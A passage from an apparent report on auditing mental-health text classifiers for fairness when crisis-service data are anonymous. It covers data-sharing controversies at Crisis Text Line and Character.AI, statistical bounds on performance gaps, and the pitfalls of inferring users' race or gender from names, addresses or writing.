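Many critics thought that anonymising the messages did not address the main objection. EPIC (2022), an American privacy organisation, said that using crisis messages for commercial research crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the service had anonymised them. Crisis Text Line had cited EPIC's earlier praise in its defence, but EPIC replied that the praise followed a discussion of the policies, not a technical review (The Verge, *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*, 2022).

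WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* argued that the real wrong was turning people who sought help in a crisis into raw material for profit. It asked readers whether they would keep texting if a reply told them that their conversation would help build a customer-support tool. This thought experiment doesn't measure how many people stayed away. Even boyd (2022), a founding board member who had voted on these matters, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that she would have been outraged without her inside knowledge, which texters don't have.

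### Character.AI users' chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. These chats were not anonymous, and in some of them users had confided in "therapist" and "physician" chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) explains that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and that the company had also assigned risk scores to some users. The buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy, in which the company had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".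 Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Character.AI also tried to keep the first bidder's backer secret until a judge made it disclose the name.

The company disputes this account of the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said on 2 December that the winning bidder would continue to run the platform, and that user data would be transferred so that people could keep their accounts and chats. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

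Demographic records can also protect people. The company needed some record of age to exclude minors' accounts, though the exclusion may not protect children who gave a false age when they signed up.

In both cases, the data were used in a way that people had not expected when they wrote, because the organisation's plans or finances changed. Someone deciding whether to tell a crisis service their ethnicity therefore has to consider who might hold the answer in five years, as well as whether they trust the service today.

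### Whether demographic questions put people off

The experiments on asking for names don't show whether questions about gender or race have the same effect. To find out, a service could randomly give people a form with or without such questions, then compare how many finish it and what symptoms they report. Fear and colleagues asked both groups for sex and age, so their results can't separate the effect of those questions from the effect of giving a name.

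In their data, 16 of the 315 people in the anonymous group left the question about sex blank, while all 296 people in the named group answered it. Some of the 16 may have skipped it to stay anonymous. Only about one in nine of those who answered was a woman, so a woman who stated her sex, rank and branch of service might have been easy to identify. People in the named group had already given their names, so they had no anonymity to protect. The data don't show that the question made anyone less honest about their symptoms, or that the 16 would have refused the whole survey if they had been required to answer it.

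Refusal rates vary too much across crisis services to suggest a fixed reluctance to share demographic information. The Crisis Text Line study reports that 92% of its demographic data were missing, compared with 1% to 64% in other hotline research. Some of this variation is probably due to when and how services ask, since a survey after the conversation is easy to ignore.

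## How anonymous collection hides performance gaps

In the earlier example of 1,000 survey respondents, the classifier found 85% of the depressed people in group A but only 60% of those in group B. If the survey had not asked which group people belonged to, the auditor would have only these totals:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not depressed | 80 | 720 | 800 |

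The overall TPR is still 0.80 and the overall FPR 0.10. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the classifier works worse for group B.

### The range of possible gaps

Suppose the auditor learns from another source that 40 of the 200 depressed people belong to group B, but not which 40. Let x be the number of those 40 whom the classifier found. The remaining 160 − x found cases must belong to group A, so

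TPR in group B = x/40

TPR in group A = (160 − x)/160

The classifier missed 40 depressed people. If these were the 40 depressed people in group B, then x = 0, and if they were all in group A, then x = 40. The TPR could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1 for group B and from 0.75 to 1 for group A.

The gap between the two rates is 1 − x/32, which ranges from 1 to −0.25. The true value of x is 24, so the gap is 0.25. But the totals fit equally well with x = 32, which would mean no gap, and with x = 40, which would mean the classifier works better for group B.

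The same reasoning works for any group. If t is the overall TPR and q is the group's share of the depressed people, the group's TPR lies between

max(0, 1 − (1 − t)/q) and min(1, t/q)

The lower bound on a group's recall assumes that as many of the missed cases as possible belong to the group, and the upper bound assumes that as many of the found cases as possible do. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives such bounds from the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which limit the possible overlap between two categories when only their sizes are known.

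The next table applies the formula to 200 depressed people.

| Cases in group B | Overall TPR | TPR in group B | TPR in group A | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | −0.25 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 to 1 | 0.79 to 0.84 | −0.21 to 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

A more accurate classifier leaves less room for a hidden gap, but it can still miss everyone in a small group if that group's share of the cases is no larger than the share the classifier misses. Crisis Text Line's model, for example, missed 14% of people at severe imminent risk. Without group labels, the model could have had a TPR of zero for any one group that makes up 14% or less of those people.

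Each group's false positive rate (FPR) also has bounds. If 160 of the 800 people without depression belong to group B, that group's FPR could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, and group A's anywhere from 0 to 0.125.

These calculations assume that the auditor knows how many depressed people each group contains, which auditors of anonymous services rarely know. If the auditor knows only that 200 of the 1,000 respondents belong to group B, that group could contain all 160 found cases and none of the missed ones, or all 40 missed cases and none of the found ones. The gap could then be anywhere from −1 to 1.

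### Why a larger sample does not help

With a million respondents instead of 1,000, the auditor might see 160,000 of 200,000 cases found, 40,000 of them in group B. Every count in the calculation would be 1,000 times larger, but the bounds would be the same. A larger sample narrows a confidence interval by reducing the effect of chance, but these bounds are wide because the data don't record who belongs to which group.

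The auditor needs to know how many cases the classifier found and missed in each of two groups, A and B. The totals provide only three independent equations for these four numbers, so one number can always vary. Kallus and colleagues prove that, in general, even infinite data of this kind cannot determine the performance gap, and they call any single estimate "in some sense spurious".

Narrowing the bounds requires a different kind of information. Suppose respondents reported whether they were students, and a separate health survey shows that group B accounts for 35 of the 50 depressed students but only 5 of the 150 other depressed people. The classifier found 30 of the students and 130 of the others. Because it missed only 20 students, it found at least 15 of the 35 in group B, and at most 30. Among the others, it found between 0 and 5 people in group B. In total, x is between 15 and 35,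 and the gap is between −0.09 and 0.53. The auditor can now rule out the most extreme gaps but still can't tell which group the classifier performs worse for.

In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in 25,000 simulated audits that combined an organisation's own records with an outside source such as a census. The true value always fell within the bounds. The average of all the possible values was almost exactly right across the simulations, but it was typically off by about 0.15 in individual audits, so it is a poor substitute for a measurement. The simulations compared only how often each group received a favourable decision, which does not require an outcome label.

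The bounds are narrower when the shared variable better predicts group membership or the outcomes. Kallus and colleagues found wide bounds using location and income in a study of mortgage lending, and narrow bounds using genetic data in a study of drug doses. An anonymous helpline may share no variables with a census, and its users may differ from the general population in ways that the census doesn't record.

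### What else anonymity removes

An auditor without group labels might try to estimate them from names or addresses, but anonymisation usually removes these too. In *DeepHelp*, a thesis on conversations from the UK text service Shout, Cahn (2021) reports that removing first names made it much harder for models to predict a texter's race and gender. Cahn considers this loss of accuracy necessary to protect texters' privacy.

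Identifiers also let an auditor link a text to other records about the same person. A hospital may hold a patient's ethnicity in one system and the clinical notes in another. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, a study of physical and cognitive problems in older patients, used notes inside a secure research environment. The organisations that controlled the data did not allow the researchers to link patient identifiers to the documents, and this alone prevented the researchers from measuring performance for different demographic groups.

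Anonymity also affects outcome labels. If a classifier gives a texter a low risk score and the person attempts suicide a week later, a service that doesn't know who the texter was may never find out. The audit then has to rely on what the volunteer concluded during the conversation. If volunteers overlook risk more often in one group, the auditor has no later outcomes to use to correct the labels.

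Finally, anonymous data make it hard to tell who is missing. Researchers usually check whether a survey is representative by comparing respondents with a known population, or by running a second survey with a very high response rate. Cahn explains that neither was possible at Shout, because nobody knew the make-up of its texters, which the research was meant to discover, and the service's emphasis on anonymity ruled out a second survey.

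### Estimating who uses Shout

Liu and colleagues studied Shout's 271,445 conversations from February 2018 to April 2020, with almost 11 million messages. They left out 85,803 conversations that were unusually short or long. Very long conversations typically involve very high risk, so the analysis excludes some of the people whom it is most important for a risk classifier to identify.

After each conversation, texters received a link to an optional survey, and 13.75% of them completed it at least once. The researchers used these answers to train a model to estimate the demographics of the other texters. They started with Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, and trained it to fill in hidden words in Shout's conversations. They then trained it to predict three survey answers from the full conversation: whether the texter was 13 or younger, had an autism diagnosis, or had a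 non-binary gender. The last category also included trans men and trans women.

The table compares the survey with the model's estimates for the whole dataset. The last column, calculated from the survey shares, gives the ordinary accuracy of a program that answers "no" for everyone.

| Characteristic | Share in survey | Estimated share | Weighted accuracy | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
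| Aged 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 95.75% | 93.37% |
| Autism diagnosis | 6.18% | 1.28% | 95.33% | 93.82% |
| Non-binary gender | 4.94% | 1.60% | 95.92% | 95.06% |

The study's summary reports a weighted accuracy of 96%, which the paper describes as accuracy averaged for each class. How good this result is depends on the weighting. If "yes" and "no" count equally, a score above 95% means that the model is right for more than 90% of each class, while a program that always answers "no" would score only 50%. If larger classes count for more, the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy, and the model is barely better than that program. Accuracy figures for each class would show which is true, but the paper doesn't report them.

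The weighting also affects how to interpret the lower estimated shares. Liu and colleagues conclude that young, autistic and non-binary texters are probably more likely than others to complete the survey. This is reasonable if the model finds more than 90% of each group. But if 95.92% is ordinary accuracy, and the model finds only a quarter of non-binary texters and wrongly labels 0.4% of the others as non-binary, it would estimate a share of 1.6% even if the true share among all texters were 4.94%, the same as in the survey. Missed cases could also explain the whole difference for young texters and nearly all of it for autistic texters.

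The model may have missed autistic and trans texters who never mentioned being autistic or trans, because the words that influenced it included "autistic", "aspergers", "transgender" and "trans".

Cahn used the same conversations with a different model and tried to correct for its errors. An imperfect model trained on survey answers tends to reproduce the survey's proportions. The thesis represents this as

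average prediction = m × true share + (1 − m) × survey share

where m is the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Solving for the true share suggests that women took part in about 74% of conversations, compared with 80% in the survey, and that under-18s took part in 29% rather than 34%. The biggest correction was to the share of conversations that texters found helpful, which fell from 85% to about 46%.

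The estimate for race is much less reliable. The estimated share of conversations with White texters is 81–83%, compared with 89% in the survey. The model predicted whether a texter was White with 85.9% accuracy, which is lower than always answering "White" would have achieved, and m was only 0.17. With m that low, the formula multiplies any difference between the average prediction and the survey share by almost six, so an average prediction of 88.1% becomes an estimate of 82%. A small systematic error in the predictions would shift the estimate just as much. The method also assumes that the model works equally well for people who skipped the survey, which nobody can check without their answers.

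Even an auditor who knew each group's exact share of the population could not tell whether a risk classifier works worse for one group. Without knowing which texters belong to each group, the auditor could calculate only bounds on the performance gap.

### Who answers optional questions

A simpler approach is to audit the classifier only on people who answered the demographic questions. This works if they are typical of their group, but it can hide a gap if they aren't.

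Suppose the survey of 1,000 people included an optional question about group membership. In group A, 75% of the depressed people answer it, and the rate is the same for those the classifier found and those it missed. In group B, people who write openly about their depression are both easier for the classifier to find and more willing to answer. As a result, 18 of the 24 depressed people the classifier found answer the question, but only 4 of the 16 it missed do.

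| | Found cases who answered | Missed cases who answered | TPR among those who answered | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 102 of 136 | 18 of 24 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Group B | 18 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The audit reports a gap of 3 percentage points when the true gap is 25. Collecting more answers in the same way would make the wrong result look more certain.

The estimated TPR is biased when, among depressed people in the same group, those the classifier finds are more or less likely to answer than those it misses. A low response rate alone does not cause this error. If a quarter of the depressed people in group B answered regardless of whether the classifier had found them, the auditor would see 6 found and 4 missed cases, giving a TPR of 0.60. With only ten cases, that estimate would be imprecise but unbiased.

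Willingness to answer can also depend on whether people are depressed. In *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019), a study of Twitter profiles, 20.6% of the 3,981 users labelled as depressed stated their age, compared with 5% of the 4,789 comparison users. For gender, the figures were 23% and 12%. This difference would distort measures that depend on the base rate, but would not by itself distort the TPR, which covers only people with the condition. Depressed users made up 45% of the dataset but 77% of those who stated their age. A classifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 would have a positive predictive value of 0.88 among all users but 0.97 among those who stated their age.

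In a crisis service, the classifier's mistakes might influence who answers the survey. A texter whose message the model fails to prioritise may wait longer, have a worse experience and then ignore the survey. No study has measured this at Shout, but if Cahn's estimate for helpfulness is even roughly right, people who found their conversation unhelpful were far less likely to complete the survey.

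Auditors can partly check for selection bias. Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, recommend comparing people with and without missing data by their standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A service could do this with risk scores, conversation length or waiting time. A large difference suggests that the people who answered are unusual, but a small one is only modest reassurance because an average over all users can hide a pattern confined to a small group.

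Missing demographic labels affect some parts of an audit more than others. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to test how they affect the choice between methods of reducing bias. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed changed it in 54%, partly because the new seed also changed which people were in the sample. Missing labels therefore changed the recommendation less often than ordinary variation between audits did. However, Tomar hid the labels only while training and applying the methods, and measured the gaps with complete labels, which an auditor of anonymous data does not have.

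### How often the information is missing

Malgaroli and colleagues reviewed 102 studies that applied language processing to therapy, counselling and clinical interviews. Only 40 (39%) reported any demographic information about their sample. Twenty-three used anonymised logs of online messages between patients and providers.

Merhbene, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Investigating machine learning and natural language processing techniques*, reviewed 45 studies on detecting eating disorders, nearly all of which used social media posts. They write that anonymous data make it harder to build training sets that represent different populations. Anonymity can also affect the outcome labels, because annotators who know little about a writer's life or background may misinterpret a post.

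In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) examined 45 datasets from outside social media, including interviews, clinical notes and therapy messages. They name privacy concerns as a main reason researchers have made little use of such data. Some of the datasets are public, but an outside auditor would need permission to use those that are restricted or require a data use agreement.

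Studies in other areas of medicine often lack demographic information too, so anonymity can't be the only reason it is missing. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% did not report the ethnic make-up of their data and 31% did not report gender. Among the American studies, the figures were 44% and 23%. Some researchers may have had the information but left it out of their papers, in which case an audit would still be possible.

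### Classifiers that never see group labels

These omissions can matter even if a classifier never receives information about race or gender. Kallus and colleagues distinguish two ideas in American law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of their group, and a model that doesn't use group labels will often avoid it. Such a model can still cause disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral policy harms one group more than another.

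The classifier in the example used only people's written answers, and it still performed worse for group B. Text often reveals a writer's group, but a classifier can produce such a gap without inferring anyone's group, if it is worse at recognising how people in one group tend to describe depression.

American lenders, for example, are not allowed to ask car loan applicants their race. When a federal regulator investigated Ally Bank for harming minority borrowers, it estimated the borrowers' race from other information. Its analysis contributed to a $98 million settlement.

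## Estimating gaps from inferred group membership

The regulator in the Ally Bank case inferred people's groups from other information about them, and an auditor of a mental-health text classifier can do the same. Some of these guesses will be wrong, but the number of mistakes matters less than whether they involve the people whose depression the classifier misses.

### Surnames, addresses and first names

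The regulator used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that health researchers developed. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where each racial group lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area, and the sum runs over all groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area.

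Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is Black or White and that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black. The area is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 White Americans. A person with that surname who lives there is Black with probability

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. Both methods assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

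Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. They report an accuracy of 86% for White voters and 74% for Black voters, but these figures are the shares of people labelled White or Black whose labels were correct. In the same data, the method correctly labelled 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled almost a third of Black voters White.

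LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates, and Airbnb asks people to judge users' perceived race from names and photos, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025).

### Guessing from writing

An auditor of anonymous chats usually has only the text to work from. A model trained on texts whose writers stated their group can guess other writers' groups, as in the Shout studies. The models that Aguirre and colleagues used on tweets were wrong for nearly one person in five. Crisis chats may be harder, because a model trained on one kind of text often does worse on another.

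The auditor needs to know how accurately a model infers membership within each group, since a model that puts everyone in the larger group can still have high overall accuracy. The auditor needs this figure for people with the condition, since only they count towards the true positive rate (TPR).

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

In the running example, the classifier finds 136 of the 160 depressed people in group A and 24 of the 40 in group B, a gap of 0.25. Suppose that a model guesses everyone's group from their writing and is right for 85% of the depressed people in each group. Suppose also that its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, so that it mislabels 15% of the found cases and 15% of the missed cases. On average, the auditor would see this:

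| Inferred label | Really in A | Really in B | Total | Found by the classifier | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136 | 6 | 142 | 119.2 | 0.84 |
| B | 24 | 34 | 58 | 40.8 | 0.70 |

The measured gap is 0.14, just over half the true gap. Most of the distortion is in group B's figure. The model that infers group membership is equally accurate for both groups, but group A is four times as large, so its mislabelled members make up 41% of the people labelled B.

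Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, prove that when the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the measured gap is never larger than the true one. Their formula for the shrinkage is equivalent to

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the same share for B. In the example, the factor is 0.96 + 0.59 − 1, or about 0.54. If group B had only 10 of the 200 cases, the factor would fall to 0.22, and a gap of 0.25 would look like 0.06.

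An auditor who ignores errors in inferred group membership can miss real gaps. Imana and colleagues showed this in simulated audits of online advertising, which test whether a platform shows adverts, such as those for jobs, to some groups more than others. Uncorrected guesses about group membership hid real differences when the sample or the difference was small.

### Correcting for known error rates

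If the auditor knows that the model is right for 85% of each group, the true gap can be calculated from the measured figures. Let n be the number of depressed people in group B. The model labelled 58 people B, so

58 = 0.85n + 0.15(200 − n)

which gives n = 40. Let x be the number of these whom the classifier found. Of the 160 found cases, the model labelled 40.8 as B, so

40.8 = 0.85x + 0.15(160 − x)

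which gives x = 24. The TPR is therefore 24/40 = 0.60 for group B and 136/160 = 0.85 for group A.

This calculation estimates how many of the cases the classifier found, and how many of those it missed, belong to group B, without deciding which ones do. Statisticians call this quantification, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes it for fairness audits.

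The correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If the model's real accuracy is 85%, the corrected gap is 0.19 when the auditor assumes 90% and 0.37 when the auditor assumes 80%. The correction also magnifies chance variation. The 95% margin of error on the gap rises from 0.16 with true group labels to about 0.24 with inferred labels after correction, even if the error rates are known exactly, so this sample barely distinguishes a gap of 0.25 from zero.

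Awasthi and colleagues tested the correction on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model predicted from age and playing ability whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another inferred nationality from the player's name. The true gap averaged 0.14. Uncorrected estimates were off by 0.083 on average. With 250 players of known nationality to estimate the error rates, the corrected estimates were off by 0.046. With only 100 such players, they were off by 0.054, compared with 0.084 when the gap was measured directly on those 100.

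The method suited the data on footballers because a player's name has little to do with his age or ability. In a mental-health audit, however, the inferred group and the depression score usually come from the same text.

### When the same words drive both predictions

Suppose a gender model uses talk about feelings as a sign that the writer is a woman, and the classifier uses it as a sign of depression. The classifier will tend to detect depressed men who write openly about their feelings, but the gender model will tend to label them women. Depressed women who write tersely will tend to be missed by the classifier and labeled men. As a result, the inferred women will include too many detected cases and the inferred men too many missed ones.

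The next table shows the possible results. In every row, the gender model correctly labels exactly 85% of depressed women and 85% of depressed men. In the first two rows, it mislabels only men whom the classifier found and women whom it missed. The last row is less extreme, because the classifier found half of the mislabelled women.

| Depressed women and men | True TPR, women | True TPR, men | Measured TPR, women | Measured TPR, men |
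|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 and 40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 40 and 160 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 160 and 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The same tendency in the gender model enlarges a gap of 0.25 to 0.69 if the classifier works worse for men, but slightly reverses the gap if the classifier works worse for women. In the last row, this tendency creates a gap of 0.20 where none exists. Correcting for known error rates divides that 0.20 by 0.54, which increases the false gap to 0.38. In the first row, the correction gives an impossible gap of 1.27, so the auditor would at least know that something is wrong.

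Awasthi and colleagues prove that even the most accurate possible guess at group membership can produce a completely wrong estimate of the gap. Their example amounts to six people, four of whom have the condition, two in each group. The classifier flags everyone who uses a certain word, which finds one of the two cases in each group, so the true gap is zero. But two of the three people who use the word belong to the first group, and two of the three who don't belong to the second, so the most accurate guess assigns everyone who uses the word to the first group and everyone else to the second. Among people with the condition, the classifier therefore flags everyone assigned to the first group and nobody assigned to the second. The measured gap is 1, the largest possible, and assigning groups by coin toss would have produced a better estimate.

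A more accurate guess does not always give a better estimate either. Awasthi and colleagues trained several models to guess gender in US census data and used the guesses to audit a classifier that predicts high income. The true gap in TPR was 0.115. Guesses from a model with 83.8% accuracy gave an estimate of 0.205, while those from the least accurate model, at 82.7%, gave 0.120. The researchers also tried the correction on this data, where the gender models' mistakes were clearly related to the income classifier's, and the uncorrected estimate was closer to the true gap.

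### The same problem with addresses

Place of residence can have the same effect as shared words. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

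Xin and colleagues measured such an effect in North Carolina. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their zip code, age group and gender. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters'. When the researchers isolated the effect of mixing people from different groups, the gap shrank to $1.71, as the theory predicts. But when they ran the full analysis with inferred race, the gap grew to $3.42.

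The enlargement arose because both BIFSG's mistakes and the premiums varied with the racial make-up of zip codes. The mistakes remained associated with premiums after the researchers accounted for each zip code's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the gaps were smaller with inferred race than with self-reported race. The premiums depended only on zip code, age and gender, so location probably influenced them more than it would influence real customers' premiums. The situation is similar for a depression classifier that uses only text, because a model that guesses the writer's group from the same text has access to everything that affects the classifier's score.

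### Using probabilities instead of labels

Part of the error in the estimated gap comes from turning a probability into a definite label. Chen and colleagues instead propose a weighted estimate, in which a person with a 0.7 probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives the true gap of 40 points.

Weighting works in that example because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group by 10 points within each neighbourhood, but the advantaged group still leads by 10 points overall because more of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood. Definite labels give a gap of 46 points and weighting gives about 18. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that definite labels generally overstated the gap, by an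 amount that depended heavily on the confidence threshold for assigning a label, while weighting tended to understate it.

Weighting estimates a gap in TPR correctly if the group probabilities are correct both among the depressed people the classifier found and among those it missed. But models that infer gender or race usually learn from the general population, most of whom are not depressed. In the six-person example, someone who uses the word has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the first group, but only a one-in-two chance if they have the condition. Weighting by two-thirds reduces the spurious gap from 1 to 0.33, while weighting by one-half removes it.

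### Bounds, and how a few true labels tighten them

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can calculate bounds on the gap. Kallus and colleagues proved that such data can determine a single gap only if the information behind the guesses perfectly predicts either people's groups or their outcomes, or if the auditor makes a strong assumption. One such assumption is that group membership is unrelated to outcomes among people with the same surname and address. In their mortgage study, all the ranges contained the true gap in approval rates, but also zero.

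The running example gives a similar result. Suppose the auditor knows that 34 of the 58 people labelled B, and 6 of the 142 labelled A, belong to B. The classifier missed about 17 of the 58, so it must have found at least 17 of the 34, and it may have found all 40 members of group B. The gap is between −0.25 and 0.47. Without the guesses about group membership, the range was −0.25 to 1, so the guesses rule out the largest gaps but don't show which group is worse off. If the model guessed membership correctly for 95% of each group instead of 85%, the range would be about 0.01 to 0.33.

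A small sample of people who have stated their group can narrow the range much further. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine two estimates:

- The weighted estimate, as above.
- The slope of a straight line fitted to the data, with the probability of belonging to group B on one axis and whether the classifier found the person on the other. This slope is the predicted difference between someone who certainly belongs to B and someone who certainly doesn't.

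When group B fares worse, the true gap lies between the two estimates if two patterns hold. First, among people with the same inferred probability of belonging to B, the classifier finds actual members of B less often than members of A. Second, within each actual group, it finds people less often the more their writing resembles group B's. The auditor checks both patterns in the sample with true labels. If they point in opposite directions, the true gap may lie outside the range.

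In the running example with unrelated mistakes, the weighted estimate is about 0.10 and the slope is 0.25, so the range between them is less than a quarter as wide as the one from −0.25 to 0.47. The slope equals the true gap here because the mistakes are unrelated. On voting data, Elzayn and colleagues obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods.

The sample has to be large enough and typical of the people being audited. A random tenth of the 1,000 survey respondents would include only about four depressed people from group B, too few to check either pattern. Awasthi and colleagues propose asking for the true group of people who have the condition and about whom the model is least certain. In their test on census data, this required far fewer labels than random selection. A crisis service can rarely use this method because it can't contact anonymous texters again.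 It can only ask everyone when they text, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

For calibration, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give a worst-case limit that requires only the model's error rate in guessing the group. It makes no assumption about who gets the wrong label. The true calibration error is at most the error measured with inferred groups plus

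min(e, √(m × e))

where e is the share of people whose group the model gets wrong and m is the classifier's mean squared error. With e = 0.15 and m = 0.09, this adds 0.116. Their measure multiplies a group's error by its share of the population, so for a group that makes up a fifth of people, the average score could still be wrong by 0.58. The limit only becomes useful for a small group when the guesses are nearly perfect. With e = 0.01, the corresponding figure is 0.05.

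### What population statistics can add

An auditor may have totals for each group but no data on individuals. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that publishes how many people in each US state it considers at risk of diabetes, while government agencies publish how many people in each state have the disease.

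A classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the same TPR and FPR everywhere. In a state with base rate p, it must therefore flag a share of

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

of the population. On a graph of flag rates against base rates, all the states would lie on one straight line. Suppose three states have base rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and flag rates of 15%, 30% and 25%. A line through the first and last points gives 20% for the middle state, not 30%, so the classifier must be treating some states differently.

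Sabato and Yom-Tov turn this idea into a lower bound on unfairness and error combined, where unfairness is the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common standard. The bound is often loose with two groups, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The method also requires each group's flag rate, which an anonymous helpline doesn't have for gender or race. A helpline that records each texter's region could use the method to compare regions, but it would need the rate of suicidal thoughts among its own texters in each region, which may be very different from the rate in the region's population.

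### Looking for badly served people without group labels

An auditor or developer can look for any set of people whom the classifier serves badly, without guessing their demographic groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for incomplete demographic data, including several training methods that improve results for the people the classifier serves worst. Some give more weight to the examples with the largest errors. Others train a second model to find regions of the data where the classifier does badly, then give more weight to examples from those regions.

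Wang and colleagues warn that the worst-off group may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than members of a disadvantaged community, and that outliers can have a strong influence. In the running example, the worst-served fifth of depressed people are the 40 whom the classifier missed. Twenty-four of them belong to group A, although group B has the lower TPR. Training that concentrates on these 40 would therefore give more weight to group A's missed cases than to group B's.

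Searching for clusters of similar texts avoids choosing people only because the classifier missed them. Suppose 40 of the 200 depressed people write mainly about pain and tiredness rather than sadness. The classifier finds 16 of these 40 (40%) and 144 of the other 160 (90%). The developer can then collect more texts like those 40 people's without guessing anyone's gender or race.

The auditor still can't tell whether there is a gap between groups. If 16 of the 40 belong to group A and 24 to group B, and the classifier finds 40% of each, the cluster accounts for all of the 0.25 gap. But if 32 belong to A and 8 to B, the same proportions as among all depressed people, there is no gap. The texts and the classifier's results would be the same in both cases. Raising the TPR within the cluster to 90% would help people in either case, so a cluster search can be a good way to improve a classifier,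 but it can't replace a fairness audit.

### Whether to infer people's groups at all

Texters may deliberately leave questions about gender and ethnicity blank, and an auditor who infers the answers overrides that choice. The guess may also be wrong. Awasthi and colleagues note that misgendering someone can cause substantial harm, and that a model built only for an internal audit may later be used for other purposes. For example, a model that can infer which of a crisis service's texters are transgender could expose them if the service shared the model or lost control of its data.

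Inferred labels can also weaken anonymity. In the workplace survey described earlier, gender, age band and ethnic group were enough to single out seven employees. A model that labels every chat with guesses at these three facts makes it easier to search for a particular person, and a wrong guess may cast suspicion on someone else.

Auditors who refuse to infer group membership may miss a gap like the one in the running example. Awasthi and colleagues argue that preliminary evidence of bias can help persuade an organisation to pay for a more careful evaluation. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race gave the wrong size for disparities but could still help detect their direction. But when group membership is inferred from the same text that the classifier scores, even the direction can be wrong, as the example with women and men shows.

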